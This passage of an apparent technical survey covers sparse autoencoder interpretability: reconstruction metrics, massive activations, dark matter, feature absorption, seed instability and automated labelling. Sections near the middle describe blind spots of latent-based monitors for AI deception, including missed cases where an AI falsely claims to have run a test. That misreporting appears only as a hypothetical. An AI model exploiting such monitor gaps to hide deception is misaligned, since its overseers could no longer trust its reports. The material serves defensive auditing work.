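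Chen and colleagues conclude that small and large models represent features in highly similar ways. Lindsey and colleagues' preliminary comparison of three model sizes suggests an exception in the middle layers. Those of the smallest model differed from those of the two larger ones, while the early layers of all three had much in common, as did the late layers. Researchers often place their SAEs in the middle layers, so a converted dictionary may lack some of the features that appear only in the larger model. Further training can add these features only if the training text contains enough examples of them and the dictionary has spare latents.

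## Measuring what the reconstruction leaves out

Before interpreting a dictionary's latents, a researcher should check how much of the activation the dictionary reproduces. The error, e = x − x̂, is the part of the activation x that is missing from the reconstruction x̂. Researchers usually judge the error by its size and by how much worse the language model predicts text when x̂ replaces x. These two measures can lead to very different assessments of the same dictionary.

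### Explained variance and spliced loss

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. Explained variance is 1 − FVU. It is 100% for a perfect reconstruction, zero for an SAE that always outputs the mean, and negative for one that does worse than that.

To measure spliced loss, researchers run the same text through the model twice, once normally and once with x̂ in place of x, and compare the average prediction losses. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A rise of 0.1 nats in the average loss means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 10% lower.

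A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first has a variance of 99 and no effect on the output. The second determines whether the next word is "is" or "are". It is +1 or −1 equally often, so its variance is 1. With the true activation, the model gives the right verb a probability of 98%, for a loss of 0.02 nats.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probability of the right verb | Loss |
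|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces only the first coordinate | 99% | 50% | 0.69 nats |
| Reproduces only the second coordinate | 1% | 98% | 0.02 nats |

Real models have directions like the first coordinate. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which the highest-variance direction at one site had no measurable function after the first token of a text. An SAE trained on squared error assigned 593 latents to that direction, while one trained end to end assigned two.

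They also cite the opposite case, from experiments on proprietary models. Researchers split the vector for a concept into a small part, chosen for its expected effect on the output, and a remainder. The small part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for that of a second concept brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

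Spliced loss detects such failures, but it is averaged over tokens. If the reconstruction raised the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by only 0.0005 nats. Spliced loss also depends on where the reconstruction is inserted. Replacing the residual stream changes everything that later layers read, while replacing an MLP's output leaves the rest of the stream intact, so the same rise in loss can mean a much worse reconstruction at the MLP.

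### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In the best-known measurement for a commercial model, Templeton and colleagues found that each of their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token, leaving up to 35% unexplained. They gave the same lower bound for all three, so it is unclear how much more the largest SAE explained than the smallest, which had 1/32 as many latents.

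When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from their dictionary of 16 million latents, it predicted text about as well as a similar model trained with a tenth of the pretraining compute. This comparison uses average prediction loss, so individual abilities may decline to different degrees.

A tenth of the compute sounds worse than it may be, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss fell with the 0.05 power of compute, for example, a model trained with a tenth as much would have a loss only 12% higher. But it is a more honest figure than the score many earlier papers used, which is called loss recovered:

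1 − (rise in loss with the reconstruction ÷ rise in loss with the activation set to zero)

The same GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on this measure. Setting the residual stream to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, a score of 98.2% would mean that the reconstruction still raised it by 0.18 nats. Some researchers replace the activation with its mean instead of zero, and Shi and colleagues warn that the two versions of the score are not comparable. Reports of loss recovered should therefore also give the rise in loss in nats.

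Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens, and tokens near the start of a text are easier to reconstruct than later ones. Someone who plans to use an SAE on long conversations should test it on long conversations.

### Qwen3-Instruct SAE, layer by layer

He and colleagues measured both scores at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from 2025. On the residual stream and MLP outputs, the SAEs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers. They did much worse in the next three, then gradually improved through the remaining 23. The researchers suggest that early layers hold simple local features, the next few mix them heavily, and deeper representations are more stable, but they did not test this explanation.

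Explained variance barely reflected some of these differences. Raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions. In the larger Qwen3-4B, SAEs on attention outputs had high explained variance, and those on the MLP outputs of the middle layers had notably lower values. Yet the model predicted text better with reconstructed MLP outputs than with reconstructed attention outputs, so choosing between these SAEs by explained variance alone would mean choosing the ones that damage the model more.

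He et al. tested their SAEs on the same kind of educational web text they trained them on, so the results are limited evidence of how well the SAEs reconstruct chat.

### How a few huge activations inflate the score

When a sparse autoencoder explains more than 99% of the variance, a single direction can account for most of it. Early layers write extremely large values into a few coordinates, which produces the very long vectors that researchers often filter out before training. These massive activations attract attention from other tokens and can be almost independent of the text.

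Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how they affect SAEs in ten language models. In the middle layers, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component (PC1), which is the direction in which activations vary most. Delisle and Tan call the variance in all other directions content variance. If w is PC1's share of the total, then

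FVU_total = w · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) · FVU_content

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total ÷ (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w was 99.888% and the total FVU was 0.00037. Dividing the FVU by 1 − w, which is 0.00112, gives 0.33, so the SAE failed to explain a third of the content even though it explained 99.96% of the variance.

The table gives the results for five of the models, with 64 active latents per token.

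| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance | Explained content variance | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

Gemma 2 9B has the worst headline score and the smallest rise in loss. The dictionaries were only four times as wide as the residual stream and were trained on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so SAEs can reach better content scores than these. The term "content variance" is imperfect because the model uses PC1 to direct attention.

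### What the massive activations do to the latents

A direction that large also distorts the dictionary. TopK training does not favor the simplest way to reconstruct PC1, which is a single latent that points along it. Suppose two latents point 60 degrees from PC1, on opposite sides, and both fire at strength 1,000. Each contributes 500 along PC1 and 866 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts cancel, and the sum is exactly 1,000 along PC1.

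Suppose a researcher now switches off one of the two latents to measure its effect. This leaves a sideways vector of length 866 that the model never produces by itself, and the model's predictions get much worse. The latent therefore looks very important, although its direction was an accident of training. In the five worst-affected models, an average of about 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no counterpart when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start, compared with an average of 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random, depending on the model. An auditor who reads only the latents with the largest effects on the loss would therefore be studying mostly latents whose directions are accidents of training.

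To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the seven affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then had a counterpart in other runs. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the unexplained content fell by a third and the rise in loss dropped from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In most other models, reconstruction improved only slightly.

For an existing dictionary, excluding every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more from the ranking is enough. This removed less than 4% of the live latents and made the rest of the ranking about as reproducible as retraining did. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK also worked in GPT-2, because two slanted latents need a larger total strength than one aligned latent. Later designs dropped the L1 penalty because it caused shrinkage, but it had also prevented this problem.

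### What the released dictionaries score

Most public suites avoid the worst inflation because their developers discarded start tokens or rescaled the activations. Delisle and Tan tested 51 released SAEs on Wikipedia text. The table shows some of the wider dictionaries, all trained on the residual stream. It includes two recent releases, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, and two suites from 2024 for comparison.

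| Suite, model and layer | Latents | Active latents | Explained variance | Explained content variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 65,536 | 57 | 95.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 88.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B, layer 22 | 65,536 | 62 | 82.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B, layer 7 | 65,536 | 100 | 79.2% | 78.6% |
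| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 100 | 72.3% | 71.7% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 131,072 | 110 | 85.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1 8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 68.2% | 67.5% |

The best headline score, 95.0%, comes from an early layer of a model with a billion parameters. In the middle of that model, the reconstruction leaves out a quarter of the content, about the same share as in the middle of the much larger Qwen3-8B.

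The choice of test tokens strongly affects the Llama scores. Delisle and Tan's SAE for the middle of Llama-3.1 8B explained 99.2% of the variance, while the Llama Scope dictionary at the same layer explained 68.2%. Most of this gap disappears on content variance, where the scores are 74.5% and 67.5%. Llama's massive activations are concentrated at the start token, which the Llama Scope test leaves out. Excluding the first token lowers PC1's share of the variance in Llama from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B PC1's share is still 99.7%.

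The Qwen-Scope rows in the table exclude the roughly 0.8% of tokens with extremely long activations, because the Qwen team had removed such tokens from training. When Delisle and Tan put them back, the SAE at layer 7 did worse than one that always outputs the mean. At layer 18, explained variance rose from 72% to 85%, while the error outside PC1 grew to nearly 16 times the content variance. The SAE reconstructed the added tokens very poorly, but it got enough of PC1 right to raise explained variance. Users of this suite need to apply the same filter, but the Qwen team did not specify its cut-off.

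### Dark matter

Even after these corrections, the dictionaries in the table miss between a tenth and a third of the content. Researchers call the missing part dark matter. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found signs that some of it is something other than features that do not yet have a latent. Wider dictionaries would eventually capture all of the dark matter if it consisted only of such features.

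One study ran SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on about 247,000 activations and tried to predict each reconstruction error e from the activation x with a linear map, e ≈ Bx + b. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, the error will contain that feature. The dot product of the activation with the feature's direction gives the feature's strength, at least approximately, so a linear map can predict this part of the error. Random noise from an encoder that activates the wrong latents would be much harder to predict this way.

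Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error, averaged over coordinates. The paper's summary of "about half" is a rough midpoint, and Shi and colleagues add that an average over coordinates differs from a share of the total error. A linear prediction of the error's squared length explained more of the variance, 70 to 95%. Shrinkage explains only part of this predictability. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted errors had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activations, whereas pure shrinkage would give a cosine near 1.

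In middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with the number of active latents held fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the linearly predictable part of the error, while the remaining error stayed roughly constant. Allowing more active latents reduced the remaining error. In other layers, larger dictionaries also reduced it somewhat, though there were few dictionaries to compare.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the total followed

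FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · M^(−0.317)

where M is the number of latents. This gives 31% unexplained for 16,384 latents, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for a million. The limit of 18.6% is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues found a similar floor for GPT-4, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that either floor applies to every method of reconstruction.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the persistent part contains ordinary features by training a new SAE on each part of one dictionary's error. The SAE trained on the linearly predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the persistent part left 59%. The second SAE's latents also scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability, as rated by a language model. These modest differences suggest that the persistent part contains fewer undiscovered features, but not that it contains none.

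Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. Earlier work by Wes Gurnee had suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful, because they raised the loss more than random vectors of the same length. When later researchers compared SAE errors with differences between two real activations instead of random vectors, the errors no longer looked unusually harmful.

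A better but slower algorithm for choosing the active latents lowered the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left its persistent part almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs at earlier sites predicted up to about 10% of the total error, so those SAEs capture some of what a later one misses.

In circuit tracing, researchers instead measure dark matter by the share of influence on the answer that passes through errors rather than latents. This share was 39% for the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model, and 63% for separate per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents. Neither figure is directly comparable to unexplained variance, because the size of an error doesn't determine how much it influences the answer.

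### What a monitor of latents cannot see

Some monitoring systems would receive only the latents, for example when a provider sends an auditor latents instead of raw activations. Such a monitor cannot distinguish two activations that have the same latents but different reconstruction errors. The missing signal may belong to a concept too rare to have a latent, to a general latent that does not fire because of absorption, or to the part of the activation that wider dictionaries also fail to capture. Even with an explained variance of 80%, the monitor could detect nearly all cases of deception or none.

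A wider dictionary may not remove an SAE's blind spots. Engels and colleagues found that small and large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. A developer can therefore use a small SAE to list the passages with the largest errors before training a larger one, and check whether those passages include the kind of text the monitor is meant to catch.

The provider can also send the length of the error vector with each token's latents. This adds only one number per token and reveals almost nothing about the model's weights. The auditor could use it to find where the latents describe the activation poorly, though not to learn what is missing, and an unusually large error could trigger a closer look. The provider should also mark any tokens that a length filter has skipped, since the monitor otherwise gets no data on them.

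A more direct test for an important concept is to train the same simple classifier on labelled examples three times, using the activations, the reconstructions and the errors in turn. If the classifier works on the activations but not on the reconstructions, the SAE has not preserved the signal in a form the classifier can use. If it works on the errors, at least some of the signal is in the part that the monitor never receives, and the auditor has a reason to ask for the raw activations.

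## Checking whether the features are stable units

A dictionary can reproduce activations accurately and still divide them in a way that depends more on its training settings than on the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). If latents met this standard, an auditor could treat a dictionary as an inventory of what the model represents. In practice, the latents change with the dictionary's width, the sparsity setting and the random initialization. Researchers disagree about whether a core set of latents stays the same across these changes, and some think individual neurons are the better unit anyway.

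### One latent for San Francisco, or eleven

Templeton and colleagues found a latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. It split into two latents in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million, an effect called feature splitting. In the largest dictionary, latents for places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

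Splitting does little harm if the narrower latents together cover everything the broad one did. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". Someone can detect words beginning with L by using both. But an auditor who mistook one of the eleven San Francisco latents for the only one would miss most mentions of the city.

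Chanin and colleagues find the members of such a group by training a classifier for a labelled concept on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If another latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of the split. A second latent helped a great deal for "L", but extra latents made almost no difference for "N".

### Why training rewards absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the broad latent is still there and seems to work. Suppose f₁ is the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for the word "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. Whenever f₂ is present, f₁ is too. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with one latent for each, and let a number δ between 0 and 1 set the amount of absorption:

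- the "starts with S" latent reads along f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁
- the "short" latent reads along f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁

On any other word beginning with S, the activation is f₁. The first latent reads 1, the second reads 0, and the reconstruction is exact. On "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂, so the first latent reads 1 − δ and the second reads 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

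which is also exact, whatever the value of δ. Only the sparsity changes.

| δ | "Starts with S" latent on "short" | "Short" latent | Sum of strengths | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If "short" makes up a share p of all tokens and other S words a share q, the average L1 penalty is p(2 − δ) + q. This falls as δ rises, while the reconstruction error stays at zero, so training pushes δ towards 1. Weighting the penalty by the length of each direction, as Templeton and colleagues did, weakens this effect but does not remove it. The "short" latent's direction has length √(1 + δ²), so the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. A TopK SAE has no penalty to reduce, but full absorption frees one of its k places for another latent.

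The same thing happens in real dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They trained linear classifiers to read that letter from the residual stream. In one Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, with 16,000 latents, a single latent seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the classifier detected the S and the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

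Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but it had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the classifier's direction from the latent. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the "short" latent supplied along that direction.

### Missed cases in a monitor

Suppose an auditor flags transcripts when a general deception latent fires, and the dictionary also has a latent for one common kind of deception, such as falsely claiming to have run a test. The general latent may not fire on those cases. If it doesn't, and they make up 30% of the deceptive transcripts, the auditor will miss at least that 30%. Reading the passages on which the general latent fires won't reveal the problem, because the missed cases are not among them.

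Lowering the alarm's threshold helps only if absorption is partial. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, the general feature's latent had an activation of 1 when the feature appeared alone at strength 1. When the specific feature was also present, the activation fell to 0.22 at strength 1, 0.12 at strength 0.9 and zero at strength 0.75.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if none of the main latents activate and one other latent affects the answer much more than the rest do. The method also does not work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so changing the activation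 at the original word has little effect.

A practitioner can run a simpler version of this check with a few hundred labelled examples. They train a linear classifier on the raw activations, collect the examples that the classifier gets right but the latent misses, and see which other latents fire on them. If the misses fall into a few subtypes, each with its own latent, absorption is likely, and the monitor should include those latents too. The labelled examples need to cover the subtypes that matter, because the check can't detect absorption in the others. Matryoshka training reduces absorption, but a dictionary trained that way needs the same check.

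### Latents made of other latents

Training for sparsity can also produce latents that combine unrelated features, like the earlier one for red triangles. Leask and colleagues point out that six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a larger dictionary may use nine, one for each combination. The larger dictionary is sparser because each coloured shape activates one latent instead of two, but its latents are less basic.

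To see what extra latents contribute, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A latent carried new information if adding it improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, and adding it made the reconstruction worse if the dictionary already represented much the same thing, which was then counted twice. Latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were below this threshold when compared with the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", for which the smallest dictionary had no similar latent.

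These new latents show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. To test whether the latents of a large dictionary are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE (a meta-SAE) on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to represent each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

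The evidence against atomic latents is weaker than the Einstein example suggests. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so its components missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another. Two latents can share a component without either being just a sum of shared components. The sparsity setting may also matter, since all eight dictionaries had between 35 and 44 active latents per token regardless of width.

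Leask and colleagues recommend training sparse autoencoders of several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Any latent that an audit depends on is also worth looking up in a dictionary of a different width. If its closest match there mixes two concepts, or if several narrower latents have replaced it, the audit report should describe the group instead of the single latent.

### Training twice from different random numbers

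Two SAEs can learn different features even when they have the same width, training data and settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They changed only the random seed, which determines the SAE's initial weights.

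Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Ghosh and colleagues later used the same 0.7 threshold to compare amounts of training data.

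Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were hard to describe, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, fired on short strings of characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses some features that a person could easily name.

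Paulo and Belrose found that the SAEs became more alike with longer training and less alike with more latents or more active latents per token. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement for small L1 dictionaries on GPT-2. Massive activations may cause part of the instability.

Latents that don't match may still describe the same part of the activation. Suppose a family of features fills a plane. One SAE might cover it with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent is then 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match even though both SAEs cover the same plane.

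In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this explanation across several models, layers, widths and SAE designs. They estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in an independent run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Most unstable latents fired rarely, on particular words or spellings, and had little effect individually. As groups, however, they reflected structure that recurred between runs. They are still not safe to ignore in an audit, because an auditor may be looking for something rare.

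An auditor can train a second SAE with a new seed, which doubles the training compute but needs no new activations if the first set is still on disk. If an important latent has no match in the second SAE, the auditor can try to rebuild its direction from its few nearest neighbours there and compare the result with the same attempt on random directions. Success would suggest that the group is stable even though the individual latent is not. Comparing the public Gemma Scope dictionaries can't replace this test, because Google DeepMind started all of them from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed also explains why other researchers found close matches between Gemma Scope dictionaries for neighbouring layers.

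### Dictionaries for a model that has learned nothing

A latent can be stable and easy to describe without representing anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of them. In some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In others, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest, or used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so a token had a different vector each time it appeared.

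For each SAE, Llama-3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the description. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

A random network can produce such results because text is already sparse. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a short list of active properties and D holds their directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE can still recover it. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks with ReLUs may also make activations look sparser than their inputs. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

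The paper provoked an argument over whether SAEs had failed a basic test. One online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, compares the result to a dead salmon study that cast doubt on much brain-scanning research. Several commenters defend SAEs. One points out that Anthropic had tried random weights on its one-layer model in 2023. Many of the latents fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Single-token latents get high scores because "fires on this word" is an easy description to test. Another commenter, however, was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of features of the model.

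Heap and colleagues' own measurements support the defence. They calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores do not prove that an SAE has found learned features, and they state that SAEs may still capture more from trained models.

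The control takes little enough compute to run routinely on a model the size of Llama-3.1 8B. It requires a randomised copy of the model, one pass over the training text and one more SAE with identical settings. Comparing average scores is not enough, for the reason above. It is more useful to compare the latents in the two SAEs that fire on many different tokens, and to test whether a list of trigger words would predict a single important latent's activity equally well.

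*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to the SAE itself, using baselines whose directions stay frozen at random values. If an SAE does no better than such a baseline on a task, its learned directions add nothing to that task. On artificial data with known features, the paper reports that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Such figures depend heavily on how researchers build the data, and the best SAE in the *SynthSAEBench* experiments did far better.

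### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the strongest recent argument for stable units. It assumes that every activation is exactly Az(x), where A holds the directions of M atomic features and z(x) lists their strengths, with at most K active on any input. It proves that if the inputs include enough combinations of features, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active features. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K active features on some inputs. Under these assumptions, the model has one best dictionary, and SAEs vary because they use too few latents or the wrong sparsity.

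The theory also predicts what an undersized dictionary will find. List the atoms from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. A well-trained dictionary of m latents, with the right sparsity, recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · (p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + … + p_M)

where C is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that the dictionary has no room for. As m grows, the sum shrinks and the dictionary recovers a longer run of the most common atoms, which resembles the frequency threshold seen in Claude 3 Sonnet.

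How much this guarantees depends on how fast frequencies fall. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², the theorem guarantees that a dictionary 100 times as wide recovers about ten times as many atoms. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i, as in Zipf's law, and there are ten times as many atoms as latents, the sum exceeds the frequency of even the most common atom, so the theorem guarantees nothing when C is 1 or more. Michaud and colleagues measured latent frequencies in two Gemma SAEs and found that they fell even more slowly. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover many more atoms than the theorem guarantees, so the experiments are more informative than the bound.

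The researchers tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors from 90 million texts.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents for each model, 73% of the latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing latents by when they fired, instead of by their directions, gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

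Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the features common in both texts. Across five text collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it, pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 latents shared 26 to 59% of their directions. Principal components depend more heavily on the data, and the median overlap between their sets was 1%, with a maximum of 15%.

The third prediction, about absorption, is that a general feature that disappears as a dictionary grows should return once there is room for both it and its specific cases. Peng and colleagues give the example of a "pet" feature that always occurs with either a "dog" or a "cat" feature. With one latent, training produces roughly "pet". With two, it produces "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent fires for all pets. With three, it can produce a separate latent for each feature. They tested this with word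 beginnings, cities and biological species, and found that, on average, recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The table shows how often the Gemini latent for "begins with a" fired on words with four of the possible beginnings.

| Latents | Active per text | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
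| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent does return in the largest dictionary, but that dictionary also had four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. The gaps in this example therefore came mainly from too much sparsity, and the latent's return is weak evidence that width alone fixes absorption. This result fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning that most public SAEs have too low an L0. Peng and colleagues suspect the same of Anthropic's dictionaries, and suggest that the San Francisco latents lie close together because each mixes in a shared feature for the area.

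### How both sets of results can be true

The headline figures of about 70% and about 30% agreement measure different things. Peng and colleagues start from a small dictionary and look for its latents in larger ones. The 2,974 Gemini latents that persisted make up only 2.3% of the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose measure how much of a large dictionary, including its long tail of rare latents, another run reproduces, and they require encoder directions to match as well. The number of reproduced latents can also grow while the percentage falls. In Paulo and Belrose's results, 42% of 32,768 latents is about 14,000, while 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000, though these come from different models.

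Peng and colleagues disagree more directly with Leask and colleagues, who describe the latents of large dictionaries as combinations of latents from small ones. Peng and colleagues describe the reverse. Different sparsity settings could explain this. Leask and colleagues kept L0 near 40 while the dictionary grew 128-fold, which encourages combined latents, whereas Peng and colleagues raised L0 as the dictionary grew.

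Experiments on embeddings alone cannot settle this for generative models, because an embedding summarises a whole text, while a residual stream also holds what the model needs to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. A suitable experiment would train dictionaries of 32,768, 262,144 and 1 million latents at one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with three values of L0 and three seeds for each size. If the atomic theory is right, the number of latents shared by all seeds should grow with width at a suitable L0, starting with the most common ones. General latents should also regain their missing cases, and large dictionaries should stop breaking down into smaller ones. If agreement stops growing, or common latents keep changing with width even at the best L0, the choice of units depends on the training set-up.

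Training the nine largest dictionaries would take about 5,000 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate. The experiment would also need a randomised copy of Llama, because random layers preserve sparse structure that could make dictionaries agree too. Agreement between seeds would show that the units are stable, but showing that they reflect something Llama learned would require a difference between the trained and randomised models.

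## Naming features and testing the names

A latent's name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", is a hypothesis. Readers usually take it to mean that the latent fires when the concept is present and that the model uses the latent in a way that matches the name. These claims need separate tests, and most automatic labelling tests only the first.

### Writing a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe Delphi, a widely used open-source pipeline, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs for Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens that activated it, listed the activation strengths, and asked Llama 3.1 70B for a short description of the pattern.

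The label depends on which passages the explainer receives. When it received only those with the strongest activations, it wrote concise labels that fitted the weaker activations poorly. Labels based on passages from every tenth of the activation range covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent also fires weakly on other landmarks, so the first method might label it "Golden Gate Bridge" and the second "tourist attractions".

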